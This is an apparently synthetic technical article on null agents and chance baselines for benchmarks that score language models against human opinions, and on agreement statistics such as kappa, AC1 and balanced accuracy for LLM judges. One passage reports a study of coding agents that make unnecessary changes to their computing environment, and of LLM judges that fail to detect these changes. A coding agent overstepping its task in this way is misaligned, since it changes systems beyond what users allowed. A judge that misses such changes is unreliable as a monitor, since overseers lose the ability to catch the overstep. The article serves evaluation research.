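# Null models and chance levels for scores of alignment with human values

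## Human value targets, alignment scores and null agents

A null agent is a predictor whose output does not depend on the content of the question. Researchers who compare AI systems with people use null agents to find what score is possible without understanding the questions. On a four-option test, for example, pure guessing is expected to earn about 25 percent. This baseline matters because many benchmarks now rate a language model, a system that learns to continue text, by how closely its answers match those of people who took a survey, judged a dilemma or gave advice. Benchmark builders often call this match "alignment" and report it as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage.

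*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave ada, an early OpenAI model, a score of 0.833 for alignment with the opinions of Americans with incomes under $30,000. A reader can't tell from this number alone whether ada matches that group's opinions well. On the paper's scale, a model gets 0 on a question only if every respondent picks one end of the answer scale and the model puts all its probability on the other end. Survey answers are almost never that concentrated, so an agent that has never read the questions will score well above 0. How far above depends on the human data, the formula and the kind of ignorance assumed.

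### Targets

The target is the human data against which researchers score a system. It comes in three forms.

The simplest target is one person's recorded answer to each item. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, asking about 500 questions on personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on biases in judgment. They held back 88 of these questions, gave a language model each participant's other answers as text, and had it predict that participant's answers to the 88. The fourth wave put the held-back questions to the same people again, which provides a human ceiling (the score people get against their own earlier answers).

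A target can also be a preference between two options. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, built a benchmark called STAR from psychological questionnaires. They turned statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion" into scenarios in which a user asks for advice and can take one of two opposite courses of action. Three annotators checked each scenario, leaving 2,262, and ten other people marked the action they preferred in each. The model writes free-form advice, and an LLM judge (a language model used for grading) identifies which of the two actions the advice recommends. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 15,000 people in five countries choose among four chatbot replies to each prompt, so a random choice matches a given person's a quarter of the time, compared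 with half when there are two options.

The third form is a distribution of answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas and economic games to opinion surveys, in a multiple-choice format. For each question, it pools the participants' answers into percentages. The main part of the benchmark has 7,167 such cases, each with a short description of the population, and the model has to predict the percentages. If 60 percent of people would flip the switch in a trolley problem, a model that predicts 100 percent identifies the majority answer but overestimates its share by 40 percentage points.

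The same raw data can often serve as more than one kind of target, as STAR's ten votes per scenario do. Taubenfeld and colleagues define the "distributional gap" as the absolute difference between the share of people who preferred, say, the empathetic action and the share of the model's 20 sampled replies that did. They also compute "directional alignment", which records only whether the two shares fall on the same side of one half. Directional alignment treats a six-to-four split among people the same as a ten-to-zero split, which is one reason they restrict it to scenarios where people largely agree.

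### Metrics

Accuracy is the number of items on which the system's answer equals the human answer, divided by the number of items. Many questions have numerical or ordered answers, however, and a near miss then seems better than a wild one. Toubia and colleagues therefore give partial credit:

credit = 1 − |predicted answer − human answer| / range of possible answers

On a five-point scale, a prediction one step off scores 0.75. On a yes-or-no question, the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy. When the target is a distribution, accuracy can still be interpreted as the probability that the agent agrees with a randomly chosen respondent. For an agent that picks option k, this probability is pₖ, the share of people who picked k.

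For distributions the plainest metric is the total variation distance, or TVD. Write pₖ for the share of people who chose option k and qₖ for the share the model predicts. Then

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

which is the share of probability that must move to make the two distributions equal. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), so lower is better. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, average it over questions and demographic groups. With only two options it equals STAR's distributional gap.

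For example, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes a Pew Research Center survey question about what priority the federal government should give to more spending on education. Of the respondents, 53.8 percent chose "a top priority", 34.0 percent "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2 percent "a lower priority" and 3.9 percent "should not be done". If a model predicts 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent for these answers, it puts about 14 points too few on "a top priority" and spreads them over the other three, so the TVD is 0.14.

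The Wasserstein alignment score accounts for the order of the answer options, which TVD ignores. Santurkar and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, to compare nine language models with the American public and with 60 demographic groups. Most of the questions had answers on a scale, such as from "A great deal" to "Not at all". To show the problem with TVD, they imagined a question to which everyone answers "A great deal". If one model puts all its probability on the neighbouring answer, "A fair amount", and another puts all of it on "Not at all", TVD is 1 for both, though the second model is further from the human answer. KL divergence has the same fault.

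They turned instead to the earth mover's distance, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD): the least total work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it travels along the scale. For K ordered options one step apart it has a simple form. Let Pⱼ and Qⱼ be the running totals of p and q up to option j. Then

WD(p, q) = Σⱼ |Pⱼ − Qⱼ|, for j from 1 to K − 1

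alignment score = 1 − WD(p, q) / (K − 1)

averaged over questions. The divisor K − 1 is the largest distance possible, all the probability travelling from one end to the other. In the thought experiment, with four options, the neighbouring answer gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the opposite end gets 0. Some survey options do not fit on a scale, so Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the calculation and gave a final hedging option such as "Neither" the average position of the others.

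Santurkar and colleagues compared the models' scores with those of people. Each of the 60 groups matched the overall population better than any of the nine models did, and most models were about as far from the population as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. These comparisons are informative, but both use people who read the questions, so neither shows where the bottom of the scale is. Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating their measure as a benchmark to optimise, but it is still used. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) applied it in *Speak vs. Know* to the answers of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey.

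Two further metrics come from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

and measures how much information a reader loses by using q in place of p. It is not symmetric, and it has no upper limit: if a model gives zero probability to an option that even one respondent chose, the divergence is infinite. An agent that puts everything on one answer will therefore nearly always score infinitely badly, which makes KL awkward for comparing such agents. The Jensen–Shannon divergence repairs this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

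JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1 when computed with logarithms to base 2. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) adopted as its main measure because it is symmetric and has fixed limits. Papers abbreviate both as JSD, which makes them easy to confuse, but a divergence of 0.04 is a distance of 0.20. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) reports similarity as 1 minus the distance, whereas Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, specify the divergence when they adapt the method of Santurkar and colleagues to surveys in Asia.

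The choice of formula changes the headline figure substantially, so a percentage is close to meaningless without the name of its metric. For the same prediction on the education question, subtracting each distance from 1 gives an alignment of 86 percent by TVD, 92 percent by the Wasserstein score, 87 percent by Jensen–Shannon distance and 98 percent by Jensen–Shannon divergence. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar effect on real data. Model answers to a survey of security experts looked consistently closer to the experts' answers under a Jensen–Shannon measure than under one built on the chi-square statistic, which heavily penalizes models that put too much weight on rare options.

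Entropy describes a single distribution and is not a score of agreement:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, log K, when people split evenly across the K options. Dividing by log K puts it between 0 and 1 for any number of options, as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) does for verdicts in five categories. The education question has a normalized entropy of 0.74. Entropy is low when a question is strongly skewed, with most people picking one option. Skew strongly affects how well an agent can score without reading anything.

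### Null agents, from no human data to the answer key

Null agents differ in how much of the human data they use, and this determines what it means for a model to beat one.

The uniform null gives every option equal probability. It uses only the number of options, so beating it shows that the model's output carries some information about people, though perhaps only a little. In a survey where the agreeable answers come first, a model that favoured the first option on every question could beat the uniform null without using the wording at all.

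The constant null gives the same option, or the same reply, to every item. It too uses no human data, provided the researcher fixes the option before looking at the answers. Beating it shows that a score does not come merely from the order of the options or from a stock response. In *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), four of the ten models tested behaved as constant agents on one question. The paper used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, in which shoppers had decided whether to buy instant noodles, which brand and how many packs, under 12 promotional offers. The four models predicted a purchase under every offer.

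The dataset-wide majority null puts all its probability on the option that people chose most often across the whole dataset. It uses no other fact about the human data, so a model that beats it has picked up more than the respondents' most common choice. The comparison makes sense only where an option means the same thing from item to item, as "strongly agree" does. If a benchmark's builders shuffle the answers, "option B" has no stable meaning, and this null is almost the same as a constant null.

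The average-human null answers every question with the human distribution averaged over all questions. It reproduces the typical shape and spread of human answers but doesn't distinguish between questions. If a model beats it, the model's predictions vary with the content in roughly the right way, which beating the uniform or constant null can't establish. Moon and colleagues use a version of this null, the human answers pooled over all 12 offers, to test whether models respond to the particular offer. The average includes the answers to the question being tested, which matters a lot when there are two questions but hardly at all when there are a thousand.

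The per-item majority null puts all its probability on the option most people chose for each question. It counts as a null agent because it needs no understanding of the questions, but it is built from the human answers to each one, so it is a reference point rather than an ignorant agent. Meister and colleagues, who call theirs a majority vote baseline, construct it openly from the ground truth. Moon and colleagues do the same for brand choice, putting all the probability on the most popular brand under each offer, and describe their baselines as "interpretive anchors rather than competing predictors".

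What it means to beat the per-item majority null depends on the metric. Under accuracy, a system can beat it only by distinguishing between respondents, because the most popular option matches more people than any other single answer. Under TVD, the null's distance from the target is 1 − pₖ, where pₖ is the share of people who chose the most popular option, k. On a four-option question that splits people evenly, it scores 0.75, while the uniform null scores a perfect 0. A model that beats the majority null on TVD has captured some of the disagreement among people, not only the most popular answer. That is a real achievement for systems that tend to put most of their probability on one option, but it doesn't prove close agreement.

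For targets like those of *Twin-2K-500*, which have one answer per person, a useful null agent knows how the public answers a question but nothing about the individual. Such an agent can already come close on average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires and found that many performed about like this agent. Their average error was low, but their predictions stayed near what one would expect of anybody. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) builds a comparable baseline by randomly shuffling the human answers, which keeps their overall frequencies but breaks the link to the individual. It also uses statistical models fitted to the survey data as upper bounds. These are informed baselines, not null agents, because they use information that distinguishes one respondent from another.

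### Drawing an answer and stating a distribution

The phrase "random baseline" can refer to either of two agents, which score differently. A random agent picks one option, with every option equally likely, while the uniform null gives that equal distribution as its answer. Toubia and colleagues use a random agent, which suits a target of single answers, and *SimBench* uses the uniform null, which suits a target of percentages.

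Suppose a question has K options and the metric is TVD. If the random agent draws option k, and the researcher treats that answer as a distribution with all its weight on k, its distance from the target is 1 − pₖ. The average over the K equally likely draws is 1 − 1/K whatever people answered, because the shares pₖ sum to 1. With four options, the random agent therefore has an expected distance of 0.75 on every question. The uniform null's distance ranges from 0 when people split evenly to 0.75 when they are unanimous. On average, the uniform null is therefore never farther from the target than the random agent, and it is closer whenever people disagree. Hu and colleagues describe the zero point of their rescaled score (a raw score shifted and stretched so that a chosen null agent gets 0) as "performance equivalent to random guessing". But their formula uses the uniform distribution, so an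 agent that guessed one option per question would on average score below zero.

Accuracy is harder to compute for the uniform null than for the random agent. The random agent matches a person's answer with probability 1/K, but the uniform null gives every option the same probability, so it has no single answer to compare. Software that breaks the tie by taking the first option turns it into a constant null without warning. Partial credit also raises the chance level. On a four-point scale, a random draw earns an expected 0.5 if the person chose an end of the scale and 0.67 if they chose a middle point, compared with 0.25 when only exact matches count.

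As the number of draws grows, the frequencies of a random agent's answers slowly approach equal shares, so the two agents converge. Meister and colleagues drew 30 samples per question from the true human distribution and found an average TVD of 0.115 between the samples and that distribution, from sampling noise alone. Any agent that answers by sampling, including a language model, incurs this kind of penalty.

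Language models can also answer in either way, and the choice affects the result. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls it emulation when a model gives individual answers that the researcher adds up, and estimation when the model states the percentages directly. In its tests, models trained only on raw text were better at emulation, and models further trained as assistants were mostly better at estimation. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times per trial in a large collection of psychology experiments and found that the repeated answers hardly varied. When they wanted to compare the full spread of human responses, they asked the models to state a distribution. For a fair comparison, a null agent has to answer in the same way as the model, because comparing a model's stated percentages with a single random draw makes the model look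 better than it is.

### Two questions and one model

A small invented dataset can illustrate the arithmetic of null agents. It has two survey questions, each with four ordered options. Question A is contested, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choosing the first to fourth options. Question B is lopsided, with 85, 10, 4 and 1 percent. Their entropies, divided by log 4, are 0.92 for A and 0.39 for B. An example model predicts 55, 25, 15 and 5 percent for A, and 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent for B. It ranks the options correctly for both questions, but it understates how contested A is and overstates how contested B is.

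| Source of the distribution | Human data used | Question A (%) | Question B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the target) | – | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 85, 10, 4, 1 |
| Example model | – | 55, 25, 15, 5 | 70, 20, 7, 3 |
| Uniform null | none | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Constant null (always the first option) | none | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| Dataset-wide majority null | most popular option overall | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
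| Average-human null | average distribution | 62.5, 20, 12, 5.5 | 62.5, 20, 12, 5.5 |
| Per-item majority null | most popular option on each question | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |

Three of the null agents give identical output here because the first option wins on both questions. Their outputs would differ on a question where most people chose another option, because the per-item majority null would switch to that option while an agent that always picks the first option would not. With only two questions, half of the average-human null's distribution comes from the question it is answering, so it uses more information about that question than it would on a long survey.

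## Agreement with a single answer when most people choose the same one

Suppose an agent gives option k with probability qₖ, and a researcher compares its answer with that of a respondent picked at random. If pₖ is the share of people who chose option k, the two answers match with probability

expected agreement = Σₖ pₖqₖ

This formula gives the accuracy of every null agent. The random agent gets 1/K, as before, and the majority null gets the modal share, the share of people who chose the most popular option. An agent that draws its answers from the true human distribution has qₖ = pₖ, so it matches with probability Σₖ pₖ².

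On the two-question example, the random agent scores 0.25. The majority null scores 0.40 on question A and 0.85 on question B, or 0.625 on average. The agent that samples from the true distribution scores 0.30 on A and 0.73 on B, or about 0.52 on average. Plain accuracy therefore ranks the majority null, which gives everyone the same answer, above an agent that matches the population's distribution perfectly. The sampling agent can never score higher than the majority null, because its expected score is the sum of the squared answer shares. That sum is a weighted average of the shares, so it cannot exceed the largest one.

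If the example model samples answers from its predicted percentages, it scores 0.33 on question A, more than the perfect copy's 0.30, because it overestimates how many people choose the first option. If it always gives its top answer, it scores 0.625 overall, the same as an agent that has never read the questions. Accuracy is not a proper scoring rule (one on which an agent does best by stating the true distribution), and tuning a model to raise its accuracy would push it towards always giving the most popular answer.

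When a model has to predict one person's answer, always guessing the most common answer can be hard to beat. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), models predict individual users' privacy choices from a profile. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 40.4 percent over five source studies, while a null that gives the most common answer to each question averaged 48.8 percent. The paper warns that the comparison is uneven because the null uses all participants' answers, including those of the users being tested, while the model is given no one's privacy decisions. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about people, but it gives no evidence that a profile helped the model more than the most common answer would have.

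### Shuffling the options

An agent that always picks the first option also scores 0.625 on the example, but only because the popular option comes first on both questions. If the researcher randomly shuffles the four options for each question, a respondent's choice is equally likely to land in any position, and the always-first agent's score falls to 0.25 on average. Shuffling does not change the scores of the majority null, which picks the popular option regardless of its position, or of an agent that answers "strongly agree" to everything.

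Answers on a scale are awkward to shuffle, because "somewhat agree" looks odd between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Researchers can instead reverse the scale on a random half of the presentations. The always-first agent then gets the average of the first and last shares, which is 0.25 on question A and 0.43 on question B, or 0.34 overall. This removes most of its advantage. Language models' scores may also fall. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that their survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, and that adjusting for this moves the answers towards a uniform distribution.

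RewardBench asks a judge to pick the better of two replies, and its standard loading code for judges that write out a verdict always puts the better reply in position A. Unless the pairs are shuffled, a judge that always answers "A" without reading will agree with every label. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, randomized the order of each pair before testing judges on RewardBench.

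### Two judges with the same raw agreement

When each item has a single agreed label and most of the labels are the same, a judge that ignores the items can also agree with people as often as one that reads them. If people label 90 of 100 chatbot replies acceptable and the other 10 unacceptable, a judge that calls every reply acceptable agrees with them 90 percent of the time. A judge whose verdicts depend on the replies gets the same score if it is right on 86 of the 90 acceptable replies and 4 of the 10 unacceptable ones.

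Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = Σₖ hₖjₖ

Here A is the observed agreement, hₖ is the share of items to which people give label k, and jₖ is the share to which the judge gives it. The chance term C is the expected score of a null agent that uses each label as often as the judge does but assigns them to items at random, so each judge has its own null agent. For the constant judge, C is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so kappa is 0. The reading judge calls 92 replies acceptable, 86 of them correctly, so C is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.836 and kappa is 0.064/0.164, or about 0.39.

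Balanced accuracy gives every label the same weight, however rare it is:

balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σₖ recallₖ

The recall for label k is the share of items with that human label on which the judge agrees. The constant judge has recalls of 1 and 0, which average 0.50. The reading judge has recalls of 0.956 and 0.40, which average 0.68. With K labels, any constant judge has an average recall of 1/K.

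The F1 score for a label combines false alarms and misses:

F1ₖ = 2TPₖ / (2TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ)

TPₖ is the number of items that both people and the judge label k, FPₖ the number that only the judge labels k, and FNₖ the number that only people label k. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the labels. It is 0.47 for the constant judge and 0.69 for the reading judge. Researchers often report F1 for only one label, and which judge scores higher then depends on the label they choose. The constant judge scores slightly higher on "acceptable", 0.947 to 0.945, but it scores 0 on "unacceptable", where the reading judge scores 0.44.

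PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, keeps the kappa formula but sets C to 1/K. With two labels this gives

PABAK = 2A − 1

so its null agent is a coin toss. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes, PABAK depends only on the observed agreement. It must therefore give both judges the same value, 0.80.

AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has yet another chance term, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out for K labels:

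C = Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1), where πₖ = (hₖ + jₖ) / 2

For the constant judge, the average share of "acceptable" is 0.95, C is 0.095 and AC1 is about 0.89. For the reading judge, the average share is 0.91, C is 0.164 and AC1 is about 0.88.

| Statistic | Constant judge | Reading judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.39 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
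| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The constant judge comes out slightly ahead on AC1 because AC1's chance term shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided, while kappa's grows. With two labels, AC1's chance term falls from 0.5 at an even split towards 0 as all verdicts become the same. Its formula therefore depends on how often raters use each label, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* describes the chance term as independent of those shares.

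### The dispute over kappa

Critics of kappa object that it can fall when one label becomes more common, even if the judge is just as accurate. A judge that is right on 90 percent of the items with each label has a kappa of 0.80 if the two labels are equally common, 0.59 if 90 percent of the items have one label, and 0.14 if 99 percent do. In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox.

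Several recent papers avoid kappa for this reason. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure of agreement between people and models on search results, because kappa dropped towards zero in clusters where nearly all the labels were the same. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating things in video, reports an AC1 of 0.879 at 91 percent agreement for quality checks in which most ratings were "acceptable". AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than kappa in simulations with several raters and two labels, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026).

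Others have used kappa to deal with imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, and it uses kappa rather than F1 because most of the verdicts were likely to be negative.

Kappa's defenders can point out that the low value reflects a real problem, which is that most of the judge's flags are wrong. Suppose the judge with 90 percent recall on each label screens 1,000 items, of which 10 are violations. It flags 9 of the violations and 99 harmless items, so 11 out of every 12 flags are wrong. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 99 percent of the time and have an AC1 of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for the judge that catches 9 of the 10 violations.

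In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can spot coding agents that overstep their task, using 200 agent runs that three people had labelled. On unnecessary changes to the computing environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human majority 98 percent of the time, yet its kappa was −0.01. Do and colleagues attribute such values largely to the prevalence paradox, since violations were rare. That explains why a few disagreements could lower kappa so far. But if both figures come from the same 200 runs, the judge and the human majority never flagged the same run. They disagreed on 4 runs, and kappa would have been above 0.3 if they had flagged even one run in common. A judge that always answered "no violation" would therefore have agreed with people at least as often. Gemini 3 Flash, which Do and colleagues chose as the benchmark's judge, also had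 a kappa of −0.01 on this check. The sample gives no evidence that either model can detect this kind of violation.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports raw agreement beside Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows more than two raters. The paper tests whether a judge gives the same verdict on a reply and on its translations into five languages. When the Command-A model judged whether replies to requests for advice, such as financial advice, were refusals, its verdicts matched 99.89 percent of the time, but alpha was 0.00. Refusals were almost absent from these replies, so the verdicts would have matched about as often by chance. On violent and criminal requests, the verdicts matched less often, 95.97 percent of the time, but alpha was 0.91. Vishnubhotla and colleagues accept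 a judge as reliable only where both figures are high.

High AC1 values need a similar check. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two annotators compare 200 pairs of answers that were meant to be equivalent. The annotators agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, with an AC1 of 0.918. Both called 183 pairs equivalent, and they agreed on a different label for only one pair. If one annotator or the other answered "equivalent" in each of the 16 disagreements, kappa would be about 0.1 or lower. The high agreement supports what Zhao and colleagues wanted to establish, that the pairs were mostly equivalent, but it is little evidence that the annotators would recognize a pair that was not.

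Much of the dispute comes from using one statistic both to measure how much raters agree and to test whether a rater's answers depend on the case. AC1 is popular in medicine, where the raters are usually trained people. For example, *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) applied both statistics to diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. Most of the nine raters were psychiatrists, and nobody had to rule out that one of them gave every patient the same diagnosis without listening. A researcher testing a language model does have to rule out that kind of behavior, and AC1 and PABAK can't do it.

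*Multi-Label Agreement* reports the argument of Vach and Gerke (2023) that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance, so AC1 estimates something different from kappa rather than correcting it. The usual verbal scale for kappa, on which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect", was arbitrary, as its creators acknowledged. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the scale inappropriate for AC1, but *AnyGroundBench* uses it for AC1.

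Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reject kappa for a different reason. They assume that the labels are correct and that the judge's job is to compare how often different models misbehave. If two models' true violation rates differ by Δx, the judge will on average measure a difference of

Δy = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × Δx

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The reading judge flags 40 percent of the unacceptable replies and 4.4 percent of the acceptable ones, so it would shrink a true difference of 10 points between two models to about 3.6, and the constant judge would shrink it to zero.

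In one example from Collot and colleagues, violations make up 8.3 percent of 1,000 responses. Judge A catches 76 percent of them and clears 85 percent of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57 percent and clears 92 percent. Judge B has higher accuracy than Judge A (0.90 to 0.85) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 to 0.81). A judge that never reported a violation would have a higher accuracy than either, 0.917. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is also higher for Judge B (0.42 to 0.38), so the choice between kappa and balanced accuracy can change which judge a developer picks. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 such choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models in 75.2 percent of cases, compared with 70.7 percent for macro-F1 and 67.5 percent for accuracy. They left kappa out of the simulation, so they support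 their objection to it only by argument.

Balanced accuracy is too sensitive to individual verdicts when one label is very rare. With 10 unacceptable replies and 90 acceptable ones, changing the verdict on one unacceptable reply moves the score by 0.05, nine times as much as changing the verdict on an acceptable reply.

### Exact match and kappa for 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa for LLM judges. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 judges from nine providers, from GPT-4o to newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 2,391 pairs of replies from MT-Bench with expert human verdicts, 350 pairs from JudgeBench with an objectively correct choice, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. In the agreement test, each judge gave one verdict per pair. The study collected about 541,000 judgments in total, including further runs that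 repeated pairs or swapped the order of the replies.

For every judge on every benchmark, exact match (A, the share of verdicts that match the human label) was higher than kappa (κ). Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation". The last column of the table gives the chance term from the kappa formula, C = (A − κ)/(1 − κ), calculated from the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa on MT-Bench.

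| Benchmark | Mean gap, 21 judges (points) | Range (points) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: exact match | Gemini 3.1 Pro: kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 38.6 | 33.8–41.3 | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.69 |
| JudgeBench | 23.7 | 8.1–38.5 | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.77 |
| RewardBench | 10.2 | 5.8–21.3 | 0.956 | 0.898 | 0.57 |

A chance agreement of 0.69 is surprisingly high for MT-Bench. With two possible verdicts, it would require, for example, that people and the judge both favour the same position 81 percent of the time. Balanced labels can't explain the large gap between the exact match of 0.849 and the reported kappa of 0.511, because chance agreement rises above 1/K only when labels are skewed. Norman and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap to balance between "A", "B" and "tie", and put chance agreement at about one third. With that chance term, the kappa would be 0.77.

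Ties probably account for much of the discrepancy. When Norman and colleagues compute exact match, they leave out items that people called a tie. If they kept those items for kappa, the two figures describe different sets of items. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 percent of the human labels are ties, that the rest split evenly, and that the judge never declares a tie. An exact match of 0.849 on the other items then becomes an agreement of 0.72 over all items. Chance agreement is 0.425, so kappa is 0.52, very close to the reported value. About 13 of the 34 points between Gemini's two figures would then come from the ties and the rest from the correction for chance.

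The JudgeBench results point to a similar mismatch. The implied chance agreement there is 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet both models matched the same labels more than 95 percent of the time, so they must have given each verdict in nearly the same proportion, and their chance agreement should be almost equal.

On RewardBench the numbers make better sense. Rearranging the formula again gives

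A − κ = C(1 − A) / (1 − C)

With two equally common labels, C is 0.5 and the gap equals the judge's error rate. For instance, GPT-5.4 erred on 6.0 percent of the pairs and had a gap of 6.2 points. The gaps on RewardBench are small because the judges made few mistakes. Norman and colleagues had balanced the binary labels by shuffling, yet they attribute the narrowing to label imbalance.

They also report results without the shuffle, where the better reply is always in position A. The judge's agreement and its chance term then both equal the share of its verdicts that are "A", so kappa is 0 for every judge that ever answers "B", however good it is. After shuffling, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure beside exact match is sound, but the 38.6-point gap on MT-Bench should not be taken as the effect of chance alone.

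### Imbalance in value benchmarks

In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked 112 people in seven countries whether AI assistants should uphold each of 56 values, such as "National Security" or "Choosing Own Goals", in settings like healthcare and education. They put the same questions to five models and reduced all ratings to "Agree" or "Disagree". They scored the models by F1 rather than accuracy because one answer was more common than the other. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an average F1 of 0.529.

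They coded "Disagree" as 1, which by the usual convention makes it the label that F1 measures. A model that always agrees then gets 0, but one that always disagrees does not. If people disagree with a share d of the values, its score is

F1 = 2d / (1 + d)

which reaches 0.529 when d is 0.36. People in the study tended to agree with the values, so the constant score may well be lower, but a reader needs d to judge whether 0.529 is any good. The same applies to differences between countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.685 for Germany and 0.255 for India, and some of that difference could arise simply because respondents in the two countries used "Disagree" more or less often.

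*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) reports scores for a random agent. The paper tests whether a model's advice encourages the values that the model said it should encourage, so the target is the model's own stated values instead of human answers. With three labels (encourage, neutral and discourage), the models had macro-F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.50, and the random agent scored between 0.28 and 0.31. An agent that always gives the same label can't score above one third on this metric, so the models clearly did better than both agents.

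Skew may still affect the results for individual values. GPT-4o often endorsed benevolence and self-direction, but its scores for these two were close to the random agent's. It scored higher on values with a more even mix of stated labels, such as tradition. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that the model fails to apply values it endorses when giving advice. But when nearly all the labels are "encourage", two thirds of the macro-F1 score still depends on the two rare labels, so a model could follow the value in almost every case and score poorly.

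*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) uses kappa to compare language models with simpler semantic baselines at filling in people's survey answers. Kappa for a survey depends on whether the researcher pools the questions. Suppose 90 percent of people say yes to one question and 90 percent say no to another. The per-item majority null agrees with people 90 percent of the time. Across both questions, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so chance agreement is 0.5 and the null gets a kappa of 0.80. Computed for each question separately, its kappa is 0. A model can therefore get a high pooled kappa by knowing what the public thinks about each question, and only the separate values test whether it can tell one respondent from another.

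### What to report

For a system that predicts individual answers, researchers should report its accuracy alongside the majority null's accuracy on each question and the random agent's accuracy of 1/K. Accuracy is the wrong metric for a system meant to reproduce the spread of opinion, because it favours an agent that gives only the popular answer. If the order of the options has no meaning, researchers should shuffle it for every item. Otherwise, they should report the score from always choosing the first option.

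The full table of human labels against verdicts is the most useful thing to publish for an LLM judge or a model tested against one label per item. Readers can use it to compute every statistic in this section, including the score of a judge that always gives the same verdict. Balanced accuracy is a good headline figure when the labels are trustworthy and the share of violations will vary between uses. Kappa is better when the human labels, like the verdicts, are fallible opinions, provided the paper also gives the share of each label. A researcher who reports F1 should name the label it refers to and give the score of an agent that always chooses that label.

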